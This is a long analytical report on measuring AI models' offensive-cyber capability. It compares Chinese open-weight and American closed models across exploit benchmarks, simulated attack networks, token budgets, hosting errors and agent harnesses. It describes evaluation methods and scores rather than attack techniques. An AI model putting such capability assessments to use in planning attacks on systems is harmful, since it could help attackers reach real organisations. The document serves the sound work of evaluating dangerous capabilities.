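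The Chinese model GLM-5.3 did worse relative to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the broader of two exploit benchmarks, so these results do not show that V8 is what holds Chinese models back. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported both sets of results from the model's launch. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, about 70% of Mythos 5's 78.0%. On ExploitGym, which adds the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks, about 53% of Mythos 5's 247.

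The results were different in Anthropic's own test, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne, which does not specify the version of Mythos. The three tests differ in the flaws they include, their time limits and their defences, as well as in the software they cover. ExploitGym, for instance, normally switches off protections that ExploitBench leaves on. Measuring how much the reliance on V8 matters would require a test that varied only the target software. For now, that reliance makes estimates for Chinese models less certain, but there is no good evidence that it makes them too low.

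ExploitBench doesn't test a model's ability to find flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating system kernels, browser engines and network protocols, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity, and some were about 40 years old. These projects are far more varied than those in any test in the table above except CyberGym. But the total is hard to interpret as a score, because it also depends on how much computing Z.ai used, and no other model searched the same projects with the same amount of computing.

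There are signs that finding vulnerabilities is less limited to the strongest models than exploiting them is. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in a short extract would be much easier than finding it in a whole program, so the claim may be weak evidence. But an assessment based on exploit development could miss a model that is useful mainly for finding flaws, which a skilled attacker could then exploit by hand.

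### Other languages and local software

CAISI, AISI and Irregular do not mention prompts, documentation or target software in Chinese, Russian or Arabic when they describe their cyber tests. The results discussed here do not separate performance by language either. Some tests may still include such material, especially since Irregular keeps its scenarios private.

Chinese security benchmarks such as SecBench and CS-Eval are of limited help because they mainly test knowledge of security, not the ability to carry out an attack. Such knowledge is a poor guide to performance. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence contests. A high score on questions in Chinese would therefore not show that a model could break into a Chinese system.

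The effect of language on models' measured hacking ability has not been tested, and its direction isn't obvious. A Chinese developer may well train on more Chinese technical writing than its American competitors do. If so, tests in English would understate its models' relative skill against targets documented in Chinese. There is no similar reason to expect an advantage in Russian or Arabic.

Much of the world also runs the same software, including the Linux kernel and V8, which is part of every Chromium-based browser. The omission matters more for programs that are common in only one country, such as a local accounting package or a government portal, and most for attacks that involve deceiving people. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees whom a model can try to manipulate, and a model that succeeds in English could fail in Arabic if it writes Arabic less fluently.

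An evaluator could measure the effect of a test's language with little work by translating an existing test's prompts and documentation into Chinese and running a Chinese and an American model on both versions. If translation helped the Chinese model more, or hurt it less, the English version had understated its relative ability against Chinese-language targets. The result would matter more to defenders in Taiwan than to those in the United States.

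### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside a company network that has four sections. AISI runs each model ten times. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models face no penalty for triggering alerts. The results therefore apply more to small companies with weak security than to well-defended ones.

The fixed order of the steps also limits what AISI can learn from a failure. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It never reached the remaining 21 steps, though it might have been capable of several. Starting some runs from later points in the chain would show whether a model that fails one step can complete later ones. This could matter for a model whose strengths differ from those evaluators are used to.

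After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges. In Zero Energy, it strengthened the network's security controls and did not plant a route to compromise, so there was no guarantee that an attack would work. Doing Life simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has antivirus software on every machine and has disabled weaker login methods. Doing Life was one of the three ranges on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which makes that result harder to dismiss as success against an undefended target.

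Irregular bases its *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. The firm works out which decisions the attackers faced, what each step depended on and what alternatives they had, then builds a new network in which a model faces similar choices. Monitoring tools react to what the model does. Some scenarios require the model to extract login details from a recorded meeting. Irregular does not publish the scenarios, so models can't have learned the solutions during training. The firm concedes that no simulation fully reproduces a real company's defences or staff.

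### When every model scores zero

A scenario with many dependent steps is very sensitive to small failures. Suppose that a scenario has 20 steps and a model completes each of them with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the scenario is

p^20

A model that improves from 50% to 70% success per step in a 20-step scenario has become far more capable, but its chance of finishing is still below one in a thousand. An evaluator who runs the scenario ten times will almost certainly record zero completions both before and after the improvement. A later improvement from 90% to 95% per step would raise the completion rate from 12% to 36%. This is a floor effect, in which the score stays at zero below a certain level of ability and conceals progress.

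According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models began to complete scenarios in early 2026. The results below come from Irregular, Epoch AI's collection of developers' reports, and AsiaOne.

| Model | Weights | Result on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed | No scenario completed |
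| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | No scenario completed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 16.6% of runs |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 29.2% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 36.7% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 9 of 10 scenarios, in a test that was not identical |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | No scenario completed |
| Kimi K3 | Open | First verified completion by an open-weight model |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each |

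Chinese models are not the only ones to score zero. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reports that the model completed nothing, despite strong results on single tasks, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reports the same outcome. Two models that score zero are not necessarily equally capable, because either could have been close to its first success.

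GLM-5.2 had some ability that its score of zero on CyScenarioBench did not reflect. Irregular found that the model often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation, then failed to carry its progress through the rest of the attack. On separate short tasks, it matched the technical depth of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which scored higher on CyScenarioBench. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 was weaker mainly at sustaining a long attack. A human operator might have been able to keep the attack going.

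Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and crossed the threshold. Irregular attributed this largely to reliability, since K3 kept track of the attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently. GLM-5.3 followed in August with three scenarios. It moved between machines and repaired its own tools when they failed, as Pogorelec reported. (In a separate test of finding flaws, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.)

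A count that starts at zero can't show how large the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was, so it doesn't establish that capability leapt in the two months between them. Exploit development is a better measure because GLM-5.2 already scored above zero there. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's capability in this area was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞. That is a large gain, though less dramatic than an entirely new ability would be.

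Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a similar earlier pattern, in which success rates rose significantly on private challenges that models had almost never solved before. This may happen again on FrontierCyber, the firm's hardest suite, which sets open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both made progress there but had no verified successes. Assessors who treat these zeros as an absence of capability are likely to be surprised by a later model.

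GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios also can't be compared directly with the closed models' percentages. Irregular counted a scenario if GLM-5.3 completed it at least once, whereas Opus 4.8's 16.6% is the share of all runs that succeeded. Suppose Irregular ran each of the 13 scenarios ten times. If GLM-5.3 completed each of the three only once, its share of successful runs would be 3 in 130, or 2.3%. If it completed them every time, the share would be 23%. The published count therefore does not show which model is better.

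### When the best models all score near the maximum

Ceiling effects have the opposite cause. When a test has become too easy, scores near the maximum tend to flatter whichever model is behind.

CyberGym is the clearest example. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it at launch, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), which supported headlines that a Chinese model had caught up with the best American ones. But on ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led GLM-5.3 by 23.6 percentage points.

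A score of 84% may be close to the practical maximum on CyberGym. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and it suspects that other defects lower the maximum further. Anthropic had reported that leading models could crash the program in more than 95% of cases if any flaw counted, not just the one described. The top models' scores may therefore differ because of how they interpret the instructions, and GLM-5.3's lead of less than a point is no evidence that it is better at hacking. CyberGym and ExploitBench also measure different skills, so some of the contrast between their results could be real.

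Harder tests can also fail to distinguish between models. AISI reported that in its Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. These results separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but whole-range success cannot rank the two Astra models or show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. Similarly, AISI found that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest range, but this shared failure does not add to the evidence that they are equally capable.

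## How a model is run and how long it may work

The developer of a closed model runs it, and evaluators send it text through the developer's service. To test an open-weight model, evaluators usually have to set it up themselves or pay another company to host it, and mistakes in setup or hosting can make the model look weaker than it is. In July 2026, for example, CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services but ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled. Such mistakes therefore mostly affect open-weight models and widen the measured gap between them and closed models.

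The evaluator also decides when to stop an attempt. A limit applies to every model, but it can cost some models more than others.

### From downloaded weights to a test attempt

A server has to hold a model's parameters in memory, and the space they take depends on numerical precision, the number of bits per parameter. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which fill about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits reduces the hardware needed but can make the model less accurate. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. An attacker with twice as much memory could run the 16-bit version, and one with less could compress the model further and accept worse results.

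The model also needs its input in the right format. The conversation reaches it as one long string, in which special markers separate the instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of its tools. Markers differ between developers, and a file called a chat template sets out how the hosting software should arrange them. If the arrangement is wrong, the model may fail to use its tools at all.

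Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. The host can keep that reasoning in the conversation or delete it after each turn. Deleting it saves space, but the model may have to work out the same things again. CAISI kept the reasoning, as Z.ai recommends, and set the reasoning level to the maximum.

Then there are the sampling settings. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them:

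p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, and at a high one its choices are more random. A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended values for temperature, top-p, the length of the conversation and the length of each reply.

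To check its setup, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). It reproduced both scores, which makes a gross error in the setup unlikely and suggests that 8-bit precision did little harm to performance.

Even a prompt that gives no help with the task can affect a model's score. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, it scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so leaving it out would have at least doubled the share of wrong answers. Nobody has reported a similar comparison for hacking tasks. The effect there could be smaller, because finding a hidden string or writing a working exploit doesn't depend on how neatly the model presents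 its answer.

CAISI also noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It attributed this to differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Its scores for American models tend to be lower too, so the gap is a reason not to mix scores from different evaluators, but it is not evidence of bias against Chinese models.

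### Differences between hosts

The same open-weight model can perform quite differently depending on who runs it. Moonshot's post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes frequent complaints about odd benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. Wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of them. Moonshot then found that its own service and another company's scored very differently on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

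Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to cast doubt on other hosts. But an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a free program for serving models, had the same kind of trouble. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's first attempt produced 218.

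The engineer traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a different data type, and a fragment of computer code ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM discarded valid tool calls if their labels departed slightly from Moonshot's format. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the labels in the conversation before the model reads them.

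After Moonshot and the engineer fixed the formatting, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM did not have one at the time.

In a hacking test, a model needs tool calls to run commands, scan networks and try out exploits. An evaluator would notice a fault that lost five in six of these calls. A fault that loses one in twenty is harder to spot, because the model can usually try again, and the only visible effect may be that the model uses up its budget sooner.

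Moonshot has published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for hosts. The checks confirm that the host enforces the right settings, then test image input, long answers, tool calls and a full programming task. The mathematics test allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer because some faults appear only in long outputs. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is not much for a government evaluator.

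By that standard, CAISI's check of GLM-5.2 covered only part of what could go wrong. Its mathematics test resembles the one Moonshot uses to catch problems with precision and long answers. Neither of CAISI's two tests measures tool calling, which matters more for hacking. AISI did not use the developers' services to run the open-weight models in its July comparison, and it reports no check against the developers' scores.

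Even so, a large serving error in the GLM-5.2 results is unlikely. CAISI and AISI set the model up separately, and a serious fault in one setup would probably have made their results differ noticeably. A small fault, or one that both setups shared, could have gone unnoticed.

### Counting tokens

In most tests of this kind, the harness adds the output of each command to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which has no other memory of what it has done. The model therefore rereads its early steps each time. Hosts reduce the computation this requires by caching, or storing their calculations for text they have already processed. Evaluators have to decide how much of the reread text should count towards the limit.

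CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens per attempt at CTF-Archive-Diamond, its set of hacking puzzles. It defines them as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text once, however often the model reads it, while total input counts it every time. The weights presumably reflect the computing required, since writing new text takes the most and rereading stored text the least.

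Suppose a model works for 300 turns. In each turn it reads 1,000 new tokens from its tools, along with everything that came before, and then writes 1,000 tokens. It reads 1,000 tokens in its first turn, 3,000 in its second and 5,000 in its third. Over n turns this adds up to 1,000 × n² tokens, so for 300 turns:

output = 300 × 1,000 = 300,000

unique input = 300 × 1,000 = 300,000

total input = 1,000 × 300² = 90,000,000

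weighted tokens = 300,000 + 69,000 + 1,800,000 = 2,169,000

The same attempt is 90 million tokens long unweighted and 2.2 million weighted. Rereading makes up 83% of the weighted total, even though each reread token counts for only 2%.

The example assumes that the opening instructions are short and that the harness never deletes or summarises anything, so by the last turn the model would have to handle a conversation of about 600,000 tokens. The example also counts the model's own text only as output. Counting that text again as unique input when the model first rereads it raises the weighted total slightly, to 2.24 million.

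AISI limits each attempt at its short tasks to 2.5 million total tokens and each run on its cyber ranges to 100 million. It doesn't say whether text the model rereads counts in full, but the cost of its runs suggests that it does. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. Anthropic charges several times that for text its servers have not seen before and much less for stored text, so most of the 100 million tokens were probably reread.

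The table shows how many turns each budget would allow under that reading of AISI's rule. The last column is for a wordier model that writes 2,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000.

| Budget | Turns in the example | Turns for the wordier model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks: 2.5 million tokens | 49 | 40 |
| AISI, cyber ranges: 100 million tokens | 315 | 257 |
| CAISI, CTF-Archive-Diamond: 1 million weighted tokens | 194 | 149 |
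| CAISI, ExploitBench: 300 messages | 300 | 300 |

The size of a budget is therefore a poor guide to how long a model may work. In this example, CAISI's 1 million tokens allow about 60% as many turns as AISI's 100 million. When reread text counts in full, total reading grows with the square of the number of turns, so five times as many tokens allow only about 2.2 times as many turns.

Keeping a model's reasoning in the conversation, as Z.ai recommends, helps the model think but can also shorten the time it has to work. If the harness retains that reasoning, the model processes it again in every later turn, which also uses up the budget.

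### What a larger budget buys

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much difference a larger budget can make. It used time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of three hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert three hours.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus drew on seven public benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and assembled 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. It found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours. The most recent open-weight model in the study, Z.ai's GLM-5, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, the same length as the doubling time.

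Those results came from a budget of 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the study's own rate of progress, that is worth

log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

A fivefold increase in the token budget raised the measured time horizon as much as about ten months of model development. An evaluator who gave an American model 10 million tokens and an equally capable Chinese model 2 million could make the Chinese model appear most of a year behind.

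But part of the increase may come from retries. Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, according to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task will succeed 75% of the time if it can retry once after failing, even if its budget stays the same. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of attempts at both budgets. The result also covers only one American model, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5 would have gained as much.

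AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a similar effect in several models. AISI ran some of its private tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and Irregular ran some of its own with a limit of 1,000 turns. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

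In AISI's own illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add between five and six percentage points on average.

Newer models gained more than older ones from a higher budget in these tests, and AISI has since repeated that recent models benefit disproportionately. A low budget can therefore make Chinese models look closer to the best closed models than they are. If two models gain equally from a higher budget, a low one understates both but leaves the gap in points between them unchanged.

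AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that this limit is low and understates what leading models can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. It also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. Success rates are then too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

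In AISI's July comparison, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models when the budget rose to 50 million tokens per task. This is the most direct evidence on whether a low limit distorts the gap, because AISI raised the budget twentyfold for both groups. But the check is coarse because the closed models were released months apart, so a moderate improvement in GLM-5.2 might not have been enough for it to match a later one.

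*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security tests cost, found that larger budgets improved results on Cybench, but very unevenly. The researchers took completed attempts and calculated what each model would have scored had it stopped earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget. But its original run had a low spending limit, which left little late work to cut, so the study warns against concluding that the model cannot make use of a larger budget.

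### The joint test of Kimi K3

The argument over budgets was most intense over the limited test of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI ran in July 2026. K3's hosting restricted the institutes' choice of tasks, but they did not explain why. Confidentiality may have been one reason, since running a private test on a developer's servers may reveal its contents to that developer. If the institutes did use Moonshot's own service, errors like those that affected Kimi K2 on vLLM would have been less likely.

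The institutes compared K3 with what they called the most cyber-capable American models and switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the precise ExploitBench percentages.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
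| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete solves of The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. But K3 was far behind the leading models. It never got as far as running code of its choice on ExploitBench, while they did so for about half of the flaws.

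K3's single complete solve drew attention because it showed that an open-weight model could carry out the whole attack, if only against a weakly defended network to which it already had access. It also pulls up the average. If K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and completed all 32 steps in one of them, the other nine averaged

(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The evidence that K3 can complete the range is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how often it would.

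The same institute can get different scores for the same model. In its own assessment that month, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points below the joint figure. The standard error of CAISI's score was only 0.9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A different message limit or a different host may be responsible. CAISI had allowed 300 messages per task, but the institutes didn't report an ExploitBench budget for the joint assessment. In the joint test, K3 led GLM-5.2 by about 8 points. Using GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's own report instead would inflate that lead to 11. Either way, the leading American models were 44 points ahead of K3.

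### Whether the limit was unfair to Kimi K3

Some practitioners think the range test underrated K3. They argue that K3 uses a lot of tokens, and that the limit of 100 million is much tighter than it sounds because it includes text the model rereads. K3 may have reached the limit while it was still making progress.

They are right that the limit is tighter than it sounds. In the example above, it allows about 315 turns, whereas a limit that counted each token only once would allow 50,000. But any limit on tokens puts wordy models at a disadvantage, and counting reread text makes that disadvantage smaller. In this example, a model that writes 2,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000 gets 18% fewer turns under AISI's apparent rule, 23% fewer under CAISI's weighted count, and 33% fewer if each token counts once. Only a limit on the number of messages would remove the disadvantage.

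If AISI raised the token limit for every model, the gap in steps on this range might well shrink, even if the American models made better use of the extra tokens. The usual defence of the current limit is that every model gains from more tokens, so K3 was treated no worse than the others. AISI's research supports the premise, and AISI expects performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. On this range, though, the leading models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps and could add at most 3.5 more, while K3 could add up to 15.

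But K3 might not have got further. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, even though AISI found that it had reached step 7 with marginally fewer tokens than any other model. It therefore probably stalled more because the later steps were difficult than because of the token limit. Critics who think AISI also underrated GLM-5.2 have cited a post by Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, but it dates from April and concerns the earlier GLM-5.1.

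The complaint about tokens is also less persuasive for ExploitBench. If the institutes used CAISI's limit of 300 messages there, the length of each K3 message was limited only by the maximum reply length, and its failure to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws would need another explanation.

An evaluator could test whether the 100-million-token limit hid some of K3's ability on the range by letting K3 continue past it and plotting its progress. Further progress would mean that it had, while a flat line would mean that the limit had made little difference.

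Counting tokens may also understate the threat from open-weight models, because attackers pay for computing and a token costs much less with some models than with others. One of AISI's range runs costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same money would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2, or more than 7 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough for 71 separate runs.

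The saving also holds for tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI cautions that real costs may differ because it did not run the open-weight models on their developers' services.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and the most capable American models completed it six or seven times. K3 would therefore match them on this measure if each of its runs cost between a seventh and a sixth as much as one of theirs. A lower price per run doesn't help if the model never completes the task. K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, so its cost per full exploit there is undefined.

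## Whether standard agent software understates unfamiliar models

Even with correct hosting and plenty of tokens, a model's score depends on the harness around it. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, design their well-known harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, primarily for their own models. If Chinese models work poorly with such harnesses, tests that rely on them will underrate those models. Government evaluators often use a plainer harness, which could also lead them to underrate a model by giving it too little support.

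### How a harness can fit badly

In each turn, a harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the record of earlier turns, then carries out the model's next request, such as running a command. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the harness stops it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure can come from the model, the harness or the combination of the two, and that an awkward harness can keep a model from using abilities it has.

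*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with several harnesses on general computer tasks and examined what went wrong. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had trouble with the format of tool requests. In the OpenHands harness, it kept asking to edit files without supplying the new content. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and Kimi's mistake accounted for 48 of the 55 runs stopped for this reason. Kimi avoided the mistake in the openJiuwen harness, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

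Error handling also affected results. A harness called PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so when Kimi started an image-editing command that never finished, PI waited until the whole attempt ran out of time. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but openJiuwen reported a timeout after five minutes, and Kimi then worked out what had gone wrong and completed the task. Someone who saw only the PI run might have concluded that Kimi couldn't do the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was less affected by this problem because it set its own time limits on most commands.

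Harnesses also differ in how they shorten a long record and in the instructions they give. For example, brief instructions may suit a persistent model better than one that tends to stop early.

For most of its agent tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, AISI's testing framework, which is a basic version of the loop described above. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the agent to match the test's public version, not to suit any particular model. A purpose-built harness adds much more structure and may divide the work among several agents, direct them to the parts of a program most likely to contain flaws, and check each finding before accepting it.

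CAISI's approach at least does not give American models the advantage of their makers' own software. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a known vulnerability affects a given program. It ran Claude and GPT models in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, but ran open-weight models in OpenCode, an independent harness. Any gap between the two groups could therefore come partly from the harnesses.

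Models do not always do better in their makers' own software. On the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex, and Claude got its best score in Claude Code on only two. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve harnesses, ran five models, including Kimi K3, in both their makers' software and shared harnesses. The makers' software did better in 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and only six of 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness.

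### Iozzo's experiment

Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (May 2026) makes the most direct claim that a better harness would close the gap. Iozzo tested five Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.7 on four variants of one known bug, with ten runs each. In Claude Code, only GLM-5.1 matched Opus. He then ran the other four Chinese models in an improved harness. The table shows how many of the two hard variants each solved.

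| Model | Claude Code | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |

These are large gains from a change that didn't alter the models. But GLM-5.1 matched Opus without a special harness, while GLM-5, which shares its base model, needed one. The two differ in post-training, which Iozzo concluded matters more than a model's architecture. A Chinese developer can evidently train a model to work well in an American company's harness, so an evaluator can't assume that such a harness understates every Chinese model to the same degree.

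Iozzo acknowledges that he used one bug and few runs, and that his improved harness hinted at the class of bug. The hint is the most serious of these limitations because it made the task easier. An attacker looking for unknown flaws could try a hint for each common class, but that would take many more runs and probably produce more false alarms. With so few runs, a change from no successes to one could also be luck, because a model that finds a bug 10% of the time will miss it in all ten runs about 35% of the time.

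The experiment also could hardly have shown a gain for Opus. In Claude Code, GLM-5 and DeepSeek each solved one of the two hard variants and still trailed Opus, so Opus must have solved both. A better harness could not have raised that score, even if it would have helped Opus just as much on a harder bug.

### Tests by people who build harnesses

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos goes further, claiming that finding vulnerabilities depends on how the work is organised and not on having a frontier model. In his open-source harness, one agent decides what to investigate next and specialised agents do the work. The harness keeps a written journal so that each agent can start afresh. Provos first used it with Claude models. He then switched to GLM-5.1 without changing the rest of the harness, and it found a flaw that had been in a widely used software library for eighteen years.

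This shows that a harness developed with American models can work with a Chinese one. It doesn't show that the models are equally good, because Provos reports no controlled comparison of them on the same targets. GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for Claude, so a fixed token budget could have cut it off early. Provos used Opus 4.7 to analyse how serious the flaw was, describing it as the stronger model for work of that depth. A smaller model based on Alibaba's Qwen could not run the workflow at all.

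Several other results come from companies that build the harnesses they test. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tests how well models find missing permission checks, which can let one user see another's data. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of real flaws it finds. In a simple harness, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (37%) and with newer Opus models (28%). Semgrep's own product scored higher, at 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5, but the company did not run any open-weight model in it.

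GLM-5.2's lead over Claude was also unreliable. By August, its score on the same benchmark had fallen to 26.8%, according to Semgrep's post on GLM-5.3 (2026). That drop of about 12 points is larger than its June lead over either Claude setup. Semgrep warns that results on this task vary from run to run. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 scored 65.6% in the August test, far above both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

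*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* has a different gap, because it ran the open-weight models only in Hacktron's own harness. Hacktron sells automated security testing, and its founders, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, tested models on 15 flaws that a web application's developers had already fixed.

Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 scored 84.0% on CyberGym in Tencent's own harness, compared with the 68.7% that Z.ai had published for the same model in Claude Code. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in Tencent's harness added only 0.8 points. The harness therefore looks far more important than the model, but CyberGym probably has a ceiling that leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

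The table brings these results together. Scores are percentages and are not comparable between companies.

| Company | Model | General harness | Company's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 61 |
| Semgrep, June | Opus 4.8 | 28 (combined with Opus 4.7) | 53 |
| Semgrep, June | GLM-5.2 | 39 | Not run |
| Hacktron | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 89 |
| Hacktron | Opus 4.8 | 43 | 46 |
| Hacktron | GLM-5.2 | Not run | 60 |
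| Tencent | GLM-5.1 | 68.7 | 84.0 |

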